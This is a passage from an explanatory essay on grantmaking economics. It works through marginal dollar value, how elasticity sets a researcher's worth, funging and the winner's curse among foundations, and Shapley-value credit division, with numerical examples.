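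A reader doubted the shortage. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions of dollars with temporary recommenders who work for a month or two. The staff member replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants other funders, has grown since its last grant, or is waiting in the foundation's queue. It might also have uses for the money that do some good but fall below the bar. A funding gap therefore doesn't show that another dollar would be cost-effective.

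### The price of a researcher

A funder that knows what a marginal dollar achieves can also estimate what a person's work is worth in dollars. In his comment, Stein-Perlman valued a researcher at $10 million a year, based on his estimate that a year of the nonprofit sector's work is worth 50 billion marginal dollars. Using the 10 billion implied by his illustration instead would make the same researcher worth $2 million a year.

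The difference comes down to elasticity, because

value of a year in marginal dollars = yearly spending / elasticity

With $1 billion of spending, an elasticity of 0.1 gives $10 billion. Getting $50 billion requires an elasticity of 0.02, the extreme end of Stein-Perlman's own range. Growth in spending since the illustration could explain part of the gap, since at $1.8 billion an elasticity of 0.036 gives $50 billion, but more probably the 0.1 was a placeholder. That would be harmless in a demonstration, but a foundation that took it literally would refuse to spend $3 million to keep a researcher from leaving for a year, while one that used the comment would consider that a bargain. Anyone who combines the illustration's 1x with the comment's $10 million is using two elasticities that differ by a factor of five.

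Neither figure justifies paying $10 million for a new recruit. A five-thousandth of the sector costs $200,000 on average. If $200,000 reliably bought another researcher as good as the current ones, the elasticity would be close to 1 and a researcher would be worth about $200,000 in marginal dollars. The high price makes sense only if money can't easily buy more people of that quality. Stein-Perlman warns in the same comment that he means the work of people already in the field, and that he thinks newcomers tend to add much less than the average.

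The same caution applies to training programmes. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* notes that the marginal graduate is worse than the median one. A funder that values a fellowship's expansion by its typical alumni will therefore overpay.

### When somebody else would have paid

Suppose a funder gives $1 million to a research team that another foundation was about to support. The team would have done the same work anyway, so the effect of the gift is whatever the other foundation now does with its $1 million. Grantmakers call this funging, from "fungible". The expected score of the gift is

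(1 − *q*) × *g* + *q* × *m*

where *q* is the chance that somebody else would have paid, *g* is the score of the project, and *m* is the score of whatever they fund instead. For a 5x project with an 80% chance of other funding, and an alternative worth 1x, the gift scores 1.8x. If the alternative is worth 3x, it scores 3.4x. A funder that shares the other foundation's priorities therefore loses little by paying first.

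Stein-Perlman thinks that always waiting to see whether other funders will pay is generally uncooperative and bad. Sempere, in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, warns that using other funders as a benchmark can turn into a game of chicken. Suppose two funders with bars of 1x are considering a $1 million project worth 5x. If each independently leaves it to the other half the time, the project gets nothing in a quarter of cases. Each failure loses $4 million of value over the bar, so the expected loss is $1 million, equal to the project's cost. Stein-Perlman has no general rule for sharing costs, though he says it is often clear who is responsible because funders have different niches. He considers most matching pledges deceptive but thinks funders can use them honestly to split a project's cost.

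A funder that does wait faces the winner's curse, because it ends up paying for projects that others rejected, perhaps because they knew something it didn't. In the earlier example of a project equally likely to be worth 2x or 0.5x, two independent rejections cut the expected score from 1.25x to about 0.6x if both funders assessed the project. If each had only a 50% chance of assessing it, the lack of funding is much weaker evidence. The chance that the project is worth 2x then falls to 33% instead of 8%, and its expected score is about 1x. Unfunded projects should therefore be less suspect when grantmakers are short of time than when they read every application properly.

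The funder can often find out which case applies by asking. One reader of the recruitment post suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why particular organisations still had gaps. An applicant's budget doesn't show whether the reason is "we haven't looked" or "we looked and it was below our bar", and the two call for different responses.

### Dividing the credit

When several funders support one project, they also have to decide how much of the result each can count. Suppose a project needs $1 million from each of two funders, and produces 10 units if both pay and nothing otherwise. If either withdrew, the project would produce nothing, so each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 10 units, and their claims add up to 20. Stein-Perlman accepts this, noting that counterfactuals don't sum to the total.

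The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the 10 units so that the shares do add up. It imagines the participants joining one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. For two funders, A's share is

½ × [value with A alone + (value with both − value with B alone)]

Here each funder gets ½ × (0 + 10) = 5 units. If A's money alone would pay for a smaller project worth 4 units, while B's alone would still achieve nothing, A gets ½ × (4 + 10) = 7 and B gets 3. Coefficient Giving usually takes credit in proportion to cost, which would give them 5 each, because this method doesn't depend on what either could have done alone.

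The choice of rule can change decisions. Suppose each funder could buy 6 units elsewhere with its $1 million. If each counts the full 10 units as its own, both join the project and together get 10 units instead of the 12 they could have bought separately. If they use Shapley values, each counts 5 units, which is less than 6, and both correctly stay out. But if A has already paid and can't get its money back, B is choosing between 10 units and 6, so it should join even though its Shapley value is still 5. Shapley values are more useful when funders are planning together, but the last funder to decide should use the counterfactual.

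Sempere considers exact Shapley values even harder to obtain for existential risk than randomised trials, because they require knowing what every combination of participants would have achieved. His rough substitute is to reduce an estimate of impact in proportion to the number of people a project needs, or the number of steps on its path to success. The result then depends on which participants are included. Including the research team as a third necessary participant lowers each funder's share of the 10 units from 5 to 3.3, even though the project and its cost are the same. Two foundations that both require at least 4 units per $1 million would disagree about this grant if only one of them included the team.
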